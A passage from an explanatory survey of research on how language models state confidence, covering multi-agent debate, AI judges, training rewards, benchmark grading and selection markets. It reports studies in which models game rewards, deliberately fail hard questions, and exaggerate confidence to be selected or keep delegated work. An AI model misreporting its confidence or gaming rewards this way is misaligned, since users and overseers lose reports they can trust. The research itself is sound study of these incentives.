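The debates described above satisfied the original condition only weakly. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, Qwen's average confidence was 99.1 for right answers and 97.6 for wrong ones. With those numbers, the agent in the example would move from 60% to 60.03% after reading one answer. The theorem guarantees a gain, but not one large enough to matter.

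Ji's panel may have failed the stricter condition. Its verdicts were right about 74% of the time, averaged over the six sets of claims. If the individual agents were nearly as accurate, confidence of 0.9 or more was more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones.

Like voting among repeated samples, the theorem also requires confidence to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, whereas AUROC and average confidence usually combine many questions. If the copies share a misconception about a question, the wrong answer may have the higher confidence, and sharing the scores would then move the group away from the truth.

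### Debates that gained from confidence scores

Zhu and colleagues tried to train models to meet their theorem's condition. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report confidence that matched their accuracy, which raised AUROC from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. They then trained the models to revise their answers after reading other agents' answers and confidence scores. The table compares debates among five copies of these trained models with ordinary debates and with a majority vote among five answers from the original models.

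| Benchmark | Qwen: vote / ordinary debate / trained debate | Llama: vote / ordinary debate / trained debate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% / 84.7% / 91.0% | 87.0% / 85.0% / 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% / 72.7% / 81.0% | 71.8% / 68.8% / 73.4% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% / 69.8% / 78.2% | 68.6% / 66.7% / 68.5% |
| MMLU | 76.4% / 72.7% / 76.9% | 71.1% / 68.0% / 72.0% |
| GPQA | 33.5% / 33.9% / 35.0% | 29.0% / 31.6% / 35.2% |
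| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% / 88.2% / 91.1% | 83.2% / 80.2% / 88.2% |

Ordinary debate did worse than the vote in nine of the twelve comparisons, and trained debate did better in eleven. The gains were largest on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not in the training data, so it is less likely that the models had merely learned the benchmarks.

Not all of the improvement comes from confidence, because the second stage of training also rewarded right answers. A better test compares these models with others that Zhu and colleagues trained to revise their answers without a reward for accurate confidence. Both groups began their debates from deliberately varied answers. On average across the six benchmarks, the models trained on confidence were more accurate by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

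These debates also required 25 responses, from five agents answering in each of five rounds, while the vote used five. Training also led some agents to stop discussing the other responses and write only a final answer. The researchers therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", but an agent can earn it without considering anyone's argument.

Lin and Hooi found accuracy gains without training the debaters. GPT-4o-mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 answered questions from four benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. They were prompted to pay special attention to the confidence scores. With recalibrated stated confidence, accuracy was 2.9 to 4.8 points higher than in the same debates without scores. Raw stated confidence improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model pair and benchmark and reduced it by 1.3 points in the other.

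Showing the scores improved the debaters' own answers, so the benefit didn't come only from how the system chose between them. On MMLU, Llama answered 82.0% of questions correctly on its own. After a debate without confidence scores, its accuracy fell to 76.7%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini's arguments often moved it from a right answer to a wrong one. After a debate with recalibrated stated confidence, its accuracy was 83.1%.

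The debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU show that recalibration can matter a lot when the confidence scores come from token probabilities. The middle columns cover questions that only one model answered correctly and on which the two models' scores differed.

| Confidence scores in the debate | Right model more confident, before debate | Right model more confident, after one round | Final accuracy |
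|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.5% |
| Raw token probability | 60.8% | 27.3% | 80.1% |
| Recalibrated token probability | 66.8% | 57.5% | 83.5% |

With raw scores, the more confident model was right in only 27 of the 99 disagreements that remained after one round. Choosing the less confident answer at that point would have worked much better on those questions. One likely reason for the drop is that debate resolves the easier disagreements and leaves many in which a confident model has kept a wrong answer. So even when confidence is a fairly good guide before a debate, it can be a bad way to settle the disagreements that remain afterward.

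### What a judge responds to

An answer's wording can influence a judge even without a numerical confidence score. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested how AI judges rate answers that contain expressions of certainty or doubt. The judges tended to mark down answers with either kind of expression, doubt more heavily. All the judges, including GPT-4o, showed this weakness.

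These judges didn't like emphatic claims, which complicates the worry that judges reward overconfidence. A debater could improve its ratings by removing honest expressions of doubt, but adding "certainly" to a claim might lower them. The safest style for winning would be plain statements without any qualification, so the ratings would still favor models that hide their uncertainty.

Judges can also believe a forceful argument for something false. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent give the true answer to a TruthfulQA question while another vigorously defended a false one. A judge built on the same model then chose between them. Across five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the judge sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. A system that relied on the judge's confidence to catch errors would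 have missed many of these. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a confident tone, though, because a vigorous defense also supplies reasons that may sound plausible.

Assigning one model to argue against another can create the same problem. Lin and Hooi tested an existing system in which one model defends an answer, a second must oppose it, and a moderator, GPT-4o-mini, decides. The system was less accurate than ordinary debate in seven of eight combinations of models and benchmark. The opposing model often argued for wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, because its role required it to disagree.

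Judges also have weaknesses unrelated to confidence. Prasad and Nguyen asked six AI models to decide who had won their policy debates. The models disagreed with one another, and the same model sometimes gave different verdicts on an identical debate. In Ji's panel, the first speaker tended to pull the others toward the verdict its role favored. On a set of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending only on the speaking order. An agent that speaks first can therefore have more influence than one that reports higher confidence.

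### Weights from earlier debates

As in weighted voting, an operator can instead weight debaters by how often they were right in earlier debates with known answers. These weights don't depend on the confidence the debaters report. The operator should measure the accuracy of the answers debaters give after the discussion, because debate changes their answers and makes their errors more alike.

Lin and Hooi's results allow a rough comparison between weighting by confidence and weighting by past accuracy. Their system ended each debate by returning the more confident model's answer. With only two debaters, weighting by past accuracy would always mean returning the final answer of the model with the better record.

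The more confident model's answers were on average about 0.1 points less accurate than the better debater's final answers across the four benchmarks, both pairs of models and both kinds of recalibrated confidence, with results ranging from 0.9 points worse to 1.1 points better. The comparison slightly favors choosing a debater by its record, because it uses the test results to identify the better debater. But it suggests that the confidence scores were useful mainly during the discussion, and that using them again to choose the final answer added little.

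A record can also show that the debate is unnecessary. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time. Its best debate with GPT-4o-mini, which used confidence scores, reached 74.8%.

As in voting, weighting by accuracy changes nothing among copies of one model. It also can't be done for policy debates like those in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, which have no known right answers.

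A system can also learn from past debates to recognize when a discussion is going wrong. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model on 304 annotated debates to predict whether the agents would agree too early in the next round. The model used the pattern of disagreements, changes of answer and confidence scores, but not the text. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1 mini reading the full discussion. A language model supplied the labels, and two rounds of its labeling agreed on 81% of the debates, so the labels were uncertain. A system could use such a warning to check the evidence before the agents settle on an answer.

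## What training rewards do to stated confidence

Much of a model's tendency to state high or low confidence comes from its training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces many responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of response more common. If the reward depends on stated confidence, the model can learn to state whichever number gets the highest reward, even if it differs from the model's real chance of being right.

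### Three rewards and the best report under each

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Under the simplest reward, it earns c when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. The expected reward is p × c, which grows with c whenever p is above zero. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

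Taking away c for a wrong answer looks like a fair correction. The expected reward becomes

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c

This expected reward rises with the stated confidence c if the model's probability p of being right is above one half, and falls with c if p is below one half. The best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a model that is 51% sure reports the same number as one that is 99% sure.

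The Brier penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when c = p. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward only by honestly reporting p. The table shows the expected rewards for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

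| Reward | Reports 60% | Reports 100% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| c if right, 0 if wrong | 0.36 | 0.60 | 100% |
| c if right, −c if wrong | 0.12 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Brier penalty | −0.24 | −0.40 | 60% |

Suppose training gives a model one point whenever its answer wins a confidence-weighted vote, with no penalty for error. Raising the stated confidence can turn a loss into a win but never the reverse, so stating 100% is always at least as good as stating anything lower. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so this holds even when the model has good reason to think its answer is wrong. If the model earns the point only when its winning answer is also right, the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, times the chance of winning. Stating 100% is still best for any p above zero.

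It works better to reward the model when the group's final answer is right. If the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right and the rival answer has a 60% chance, the model's expected reward is half as large if its own answer wins the vote. This reward therefore encourages low stated confidence in weak answers, although it doesn't push that confidence toward the exact probability that the answer is right.

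### Preference training

Most chat models also learn from people's preferences between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs without a reward model. Both methods can change a model's stated confidence without explicitly targeting it. If people tend to choose the more assured of two otherwise equal responses, training rewards the model for sounding certain, however likely it is to be right.

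Studies from 2024 found signs of this in the models of the time. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters showed a similar bias against hedging, but no preference for emphatic language. The main incentive was therefore to leave out doubt. Even so, models trained with RLHF used more emphatic expressions than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges.

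*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models' stated confidence scores before and after preference training. The scores covered a fairly wide range before training, but afterward most were near the top of the scale, with both DPO and a standard form of RLHF. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF made token probabilities less calibrated but stated numbers more calibrated.

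Newer work makes the 2023 finding look less general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages was 0.39 for six base models and 0.61 for instruction-trained versions of the same models in the usual chat format. Both errors are high partly because the models rated all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. Instruction training also combines several stages, so this result doesn't show how much preference training contributed.

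*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared training stages across four training recipes for open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses, and the end of preference training. This is good evidence that the preference stage matters, but the study measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and its preference data came from only two related sources. Neither of the newer studies tested whether a preference for confident answers caused the change.

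### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Pressure may come from tests as well as preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and others, argues that ordinary right-or-wrong tests encourage models to guess. The argument starts with gaps in what a model learns from text, which arise because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

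Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests give that response zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the rest, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10% right. The guesser wins by 550 to 500, despite giving 450 wrong answers. If tests subtracted a point for each wrong answer, it would lose by 100 to 500.

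Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they are more likely to keep the model that guesses. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, and the other gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

This argument is about whether a model answers, not what confidence it states. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer earns the same reward whether the model states 10% confidence or 99%. The model therefore has no incentive to exaggerate its confidence or to correct an exaggerated figure.

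The paper's remedy is to state in each question a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how this changes the ranking of a cautious system by giving four models 4,326 factual questions. The cautious version of each model produced two answers and abstained if the answers disagreed.

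| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: ordinary / cautious | Score with a stated penalty of 1: ordinary / cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The cautious version had lower accuracy for every model but a higher score when the scoring penalized errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This supports the claim about incentives, but the experiment didn't involve training any models, so it doesn't show that the new scoring would produce better calibrated ones.

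The models also adjusted too little to the stakes. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four ordinary versions scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining every time. Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### Replies to the proposal

Moon questions whether a model that abstains more is following the stated rule. In tests of twelve versions of small open models with a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, compared with 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their estimate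 of being right stayed the same.

A model might fail this test because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon therefore showed the model a candidate answer with a stated probability of being correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037, a result that poor self-knowledge can't explain.

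Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not reliably. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. These results don't refute the argument about incentives, since the models had mostly learned under other scoring rules. But they show that writing a penalty into the question is not enough, and that the wording alone can produce a high abstention rate.

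Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on questions with stated thresholds. After training on two thresholds, the model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test Moon had set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier RL method also failed to teach models different behavior for different targets, and presents a new method meant to do so.

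### Adding a calibration reward

Another approach is to train the confidence number itself. Using the Brier penalty alone is dangerous because a model can avoid it completely by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with this penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. In some runs with badly designed rewards, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

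Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

reward = y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

For any given answer, the best report is still c = p, because the added point doesn't depend on c. With that report, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

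If the Brier penalty counts double relative to the reward for correctness, the expected reward for an honest report is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better to fail hard questions on purpose. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on a reading task with some of the source text removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with the single penalty and 10% with the doubled penalty. On one set of maths problems, though, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so the theory doesn't predict exactly when a model will learn to fail on purpose.

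Tan and colleagues also prove a link between calibration rewards and stated thresholds. Suppose a test picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, gives 2(1 − t) points for a right answer and deducts 2t for a wrong one. The model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², which is the RLCR reward. If the model's actual chance of being right is p, overstating its confidence makes it answer at thresholds between p and c, where it loses points on average.

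Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
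| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on both kinds of question and its AUROC was 0.50, as happens when a model reports about 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly and raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar sets, so it improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as the overall level of confidence.

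The comparison slightly favors RLCR, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. But when that model was given the same prompt to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. RLCR reached 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward. Tan and colleagues did ask for confidence during training that rewarded only correctness, and the resulting model was still the most overconfident of those they compared.

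The gains are smaller on unfamiliar questions, where the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.21. That is half the base model's ECE, but seven times the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA. Training on maths gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on five other datasets.

### Later methods and the limits of transfer

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, compared RLCR with two other methods on Qwen3-8B. One of them, DCPO, gives separate rewards for the answer and the confidence, so that a good confidence score can't compensate for a wrong answer. The confidence reward is

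−|c − target|, where target = λ × (share of the group's answers that are right) + (1 − λ) × y

The group consists of several answers by the same model to the same question. Mixing in the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, but using the absolute difference can reward overconfidence. Suppose p and the group's accuracy are both 70%, and λ is one half. The target is then 85% when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong. If the model can't tell which will happen, its best report is 85%, because that is the more common target, but this overstates its chance of being right by 15 points. Tan and colleagues also note that this reward is not a proper scoring rule.

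The table shows ECE for models trained on either maths or code and tested on both.

| Training reward | Maths, trained on maths | Maths, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |

RLCR had the lowest ECE in every column, but its ECE on code tripled when the training questions came from maths. It also reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2% on maths and from 58.1% to 55.3% on code, which are larger drops than in Damani and colleagues' tests. The proof guarantees only that the best possible policy gives the best answers, and real training may not reach that policy.

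Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, replaces the written confidence number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that probability directly with a squared-error loss. In one run it reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094 on maths. When it was trained on code and tested on maths, its average ECE was 0.117. The operator needs access to token probabilities, so this is not strictly stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

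A lower expected calibration error (ECE) again didn't guarantee better decisions. When Fan and colleagues kept the most confident 80% of maths answers, accuracy was 91.0% with RLCR and 91.5% with the correctness reward, a difference too small to favour either. With CREDO it was 96.2%. The written confidence scores still clustered on a few values after training, so RLCR had 15 usable thresholds on maths, compared with 372 for CREDO.

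### Answers that nobody can check

A calibration reward requires a way to check whether the answer was right. Maths answers can be checked and code can be tested, but there is usually no such check for business advice or a judgment about an unsettled scientific question. A model may apply what it learned on checked questions to unchecked ones, and the results on unfamiliar datasets show that some of the benefit carries over. But those datasets also had known answers, and calibration was often much worse on them.

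The rewards for unchecked questions may also differ. Suppose a model gets the RLCR reward on maths problems, while preference training on open-ended questions adds b × c to its reward, where b is a small bonus for sounding sure. The model can get the most reward by reporting its real probability on every maths problem and 100% on every open-ended question. Its ECE on the maths problems would be zero, but that score would not measure the calibration of its other reports. The two kinds of question usually look different enough for a model to learn separate habits for each.

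If the Brier reward and the bonus applied to the same question, the best report would be p + b/2, capped at 100%, where p is the model's honest confidence and b is the bonus. A bonus of 0.2 would raise an honest 70% to 80%. An evaluator could detect and correct this shift on questions with known answers, but on other questions the Brier term disappears, leaving only the bonus.

Using a person or another model as the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. The Brier score then rewards an accurate estimate of the chance that the grader will approve. If an answer has a 50% chance of being true but sounds good enough to win approval 80% of the time, the model scores best by reporting 80%. An evaluation with the same grader would show perfect calibration. Grading errors can also teach the model to report too little confidence. Damani and colleagues required an exact text match on HotpotQA, which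 can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

One way to check stated confidence without knowing the correct answers is to add up a model's confidences in competing answers, which shouldn't total more than 100%, as with the multiple-choice options earlier. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, they often exceeded 100%, though by less than with the correctness reward. A total above 100% proves that some of the stated confidences are too high, but a model can pass this test and still assign most of its confidence to the wrong answer.

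## When a higher report buys influence

Training with a calibration reward can make a model report its confidence accurately, but the system that later uses those reports may reward something else. If an agent gains from being chosen, and reporting higher confidence makes the system choose it more often, it has an incentive to exaggerate even when it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

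An agent can end up optimizing for being chosen because its prompt tells it to maximize fees or influence, or because training rewarded it for winning votes or sounding sure. Its developer may also earn money whenever a system picks it, and may tune the model or its instructions to get it picked more often. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares open networks of agents to a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A reliable provider's advertisement looks the same as an exaggerated one, so the provider earns nothing extra for investing in reliability and tends to lose out.

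A high report can buy work even when it is an honest mistake. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software tasks in one attempt. They then turned each estimate p into the lowest price at which the model would break even:

price = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

The $2 is a penalty for failure. A model won the job if its price was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each completed 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini's average estimated chance of success was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. Without token costs, those averages give prices of $0.15 and $1.16. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions in the simulation and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, with prices based on the separate estimate for each task.

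Strategy can't explain this difference, because the prompt contained only a request for an estimate, with no mention of an auction. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave the models their own records on other tasks, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Such feedback helps when a model has misjudged itself, but it wouldn't correct deliberate exaggeration, which doesn't come from a lack of information.

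### Why a proper score fails at a cutoff

The obvious remedy, rewarding agents by their Brier score, guarantees an incentive for honest reports only when the score is the agent's sole incentive. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this guarantee fails when the agent also has an incentive to be selected.

If an agent reports d more than it believes, its expected Brier score gets worse by d². Let η be the weight of the score in the agent's payoff and b the value of being selected. When the exaggeration is just enough to carry the agent over the cutoff, its net gain is

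b − ηd²

An agent therefore gains by exaggerating whenever b is greater than ηd². With η = 1, an agent that believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being right loses 0.15² = 0.0225 by reporting 0.75 to reach a cutoff. If selection is worth 0.10 to the agent, its net gain is 0.0775.

The operator could give the score more weight. η would have to be at least 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4, to deter this agent, 40 to deter one 0.05 below the cutoff, and 1,000 to deter one 0.01 below. No finite weight deters every agent, because an agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, while the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is close to zero.

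The problem is milder when the agent can't predict the cutoff. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the benefit grows steadily with the report, like the bonus for sounding sure described earlier. The agent in the example raises its report by only 0.05, a constant shift that recalibration can correct. With a known cutoff of 0.75, however, agents with beliefs of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 would all report 0.75, and no correction could recover their different beliefs from the reports.

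When one agent exaggerates, the others also come under pressure to exaggerate. If the first agent reports 0.76, an honest rival with a belief of 0.75 loses its place. The rival can regain it by reporting 0.77, which worsens its expected score by only 0.0004.

### Forecasting contests

People face the same incentive in forecasting contests where only the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 and another thinks 0.9. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she exaggerates and reports more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has an 80% chance.

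In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a game in which two forecasters value both their score and finishing first. They found that forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. One real case is Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. He told Kaggle afterward that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, and had then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

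Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has only as many possible results as entrants, but each entrant can choose from infinitely many reports, so many different reports must lead to the same result.

Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

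1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

If the score is one minus the squared error, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 49.4% by reporting 0.95. Honesty is now the better choice, but the lottery is barely better than a coin toss at rewarding accuracy. Holding a separate lottery for each independent event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries makes the most accurate forecaster almost certain to win, given enough events.

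An AI system could use such lotteries to decide which agent gets future work, but not which answer to use now, because the scores can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

### What models do when selection pays

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate their confidence in this situation. Six agents (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed to supply material for 200 web search queries, and the system selected two of the six for each query. The researchers froze each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payoff rules. Differences in final confidence between the rules therefore couldn't come from a better or worse answer.

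Asking agents for their confidence again with no payoff attached changed the number by an average of 0.185, so the researchers measured the effect of each payoff rule against this neutral repeat. When the payoff rewarded only selection, reports rose by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of the agents that had started below the cutoff now reported a number above it. The system could choose only two of the six agents, so most couldn't be selected by raising their reports, but the reports no longer showed which two it should choose.

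Adding a Brier score cut the increase to 0.070 and the share that crossed the cutoff to 51.6%. The score was a weak deterrent in this test because, under the paper's settings for this benchmark, selection was worth 1 point and the score had a weight of 1. By the formula above, any exaggeration that reached the cutoff would gain more points than it lost. The agents that stayed below the cutoff either showed restraint or failed to work out which report would earn the most points.

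A second test suggests that at least some models had failed to work it out. In this test, the models could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one. Under the Brier score, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, and reports differed from the initial confidence by an average of 0.325, compared with 0.225 without the calculator. Models that understand their incentives better may therefore exaggerate more.

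In the delegation game described earlier, Arghal and colleagues similarly found that gpt-oss-120b exaggerated its confidence less often than would have benefited it, at least partly because it underestimated how well exaggeration worked. The model predicted that the user would accept a high report only 68% of the time in situations where she would always accept it. In situations where the best strategy in theory was always to report high confidence, it reported high confidence on only 72% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

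The rate across all situations was 56%, as given earlier, but the rate depends heavily on the prompt. It ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt that described the same game in varying detail, and was lowest when the model first had to write down the payoff it expected from each report.

These experiments show that models exaggerate when a prompt spells out a payoff for doing so. Arghal and colleagues also told the model that it was a "strategic" agent whose report need not match the truth. Neither study tested whether a deployed model would discover for itself that high confidence brings it more work, and then start to exaggerate. The debates described earlier give little sign of this, since models' opening bets were about as high in private as when their opponents could see them. Fradkin and Krishnan's results don't suggest a general tendency to oversell either, because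 all three GPT models in their test underestimated their chances.

### Whether reputation keeps an agent honest

A user who works with the same agent repeatedly can stop trusting it after a failure. Arghal and colleagues model this with a two-round version of their game, in which the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates. In each round, only the agent learns whether the task is easy (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance). The user sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

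Honest reporting is unstable in this game. If the user expects honesty, she will treat a failure after a high report as bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent can then claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation, so it has no reason to stay honest.

If the user is suspicious enough to stop trusting the agent after one failure, exaggerating on a hard task earns the agent this round's fee but carries an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent is therefore better off exaggerating every time if it values the current fee at more than 85% of the next one. A more patient agent still exaggerates, but only some of the time.

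The model responded only crudely to this trade-off. When one failure would lose it the user's trust, it exaggerated on 53% to 59% of hard tasks if future fees mattered more, and on 69% if the current fee did. When its reputation would survive a failure, exaggeration was always profitable, yet the rates followed almost the same pattern, at 55% to 64% and 75% respectively.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took reports like these at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated, she could avoid only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to avoid the rest.

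For example, if only a fifth of an agent's tasks are easy, a high report from an honest agent means an 85% chance of success. At the exaggeration rates measured in the experiment, it means a 36% chance. The user in this game should delegate only when the chance of success is above 60%, so once she understands what the agent's reports mean, her best choice is to do everything herself. She avoids the failures but also loses the benefit of delegating the easy tasks.

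### Removing the gain from exaggeration

Agents exaggerate because they value being selected, so a platform can try to cancel that value. In the earlier example, selection was worth 0.10 to an agent with a belief of 0.60 and a rival at 0.75. If the platform deducts 0.10 from every agent it selects, only the Brier score still matters, and exaggerating by 0.15 loses the agent 0.0225. Craig Boutilier proposed this combination of compensation and a proper score in 2011 for human experts with a stake in the decision they advise on.

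The method needs an accurate estimate of how much an agent benefits from being selected. If selection is worth 0.05 more than the platform deducts, an agent can profitably exaggerate by up to √0.05, or about 0.22. Zhou and colleagues therefore charge a selected agent for the value that other agents lose because it took part, calculated from those agents' own reports, and credit it if its answer is right.

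Suppose there is one place and a right answer in it is worth 1 point. The agent with a belief of 0.60 would face a charge of 0.75 for displacing its rival and could expect a credit of only 0.60. It would lose 0.15, plus 0.0225 from the Brier score. The honest rival would face a charge of 0.60 and expect a credit of 0.75, so it still gains from being selected. Economists call this a Clarke pivot charge. With the same 0.05 error in the estimated benefit, exaggeration now benefits the agent only if the gap d satisfies d + d² < 0.05, which means d must be less than about 0.048.

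Both the score and the credit depend on whether answers are right, and checking every answer may be too expensive. The platform can instead audit each answer with a fixed probability ε and divide the resulting reward by ε. The full payment to an agent is then

payment = −benefit − charge + (z/ε) × [v × y + η × (1 − (r − y)²)]

Here z is 1 if the platform audits the answer and 0 otherwise, v is the value of the agent's place (0 if the agent was not selected), y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and r is the reported confidence. If the platform audits one answer in ten, each audited result counts ten times, so the expected payment doesn't change.

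Payments depend more on luck when the platform audits fewer answers. With six agents and an audit rate of 10%, the platform audits nobody in about 53% of rounds. In Zhou and colleagues' two test settings, the variance of payments at that rate was 15 and 30 times as high as when the platform audited every answer.

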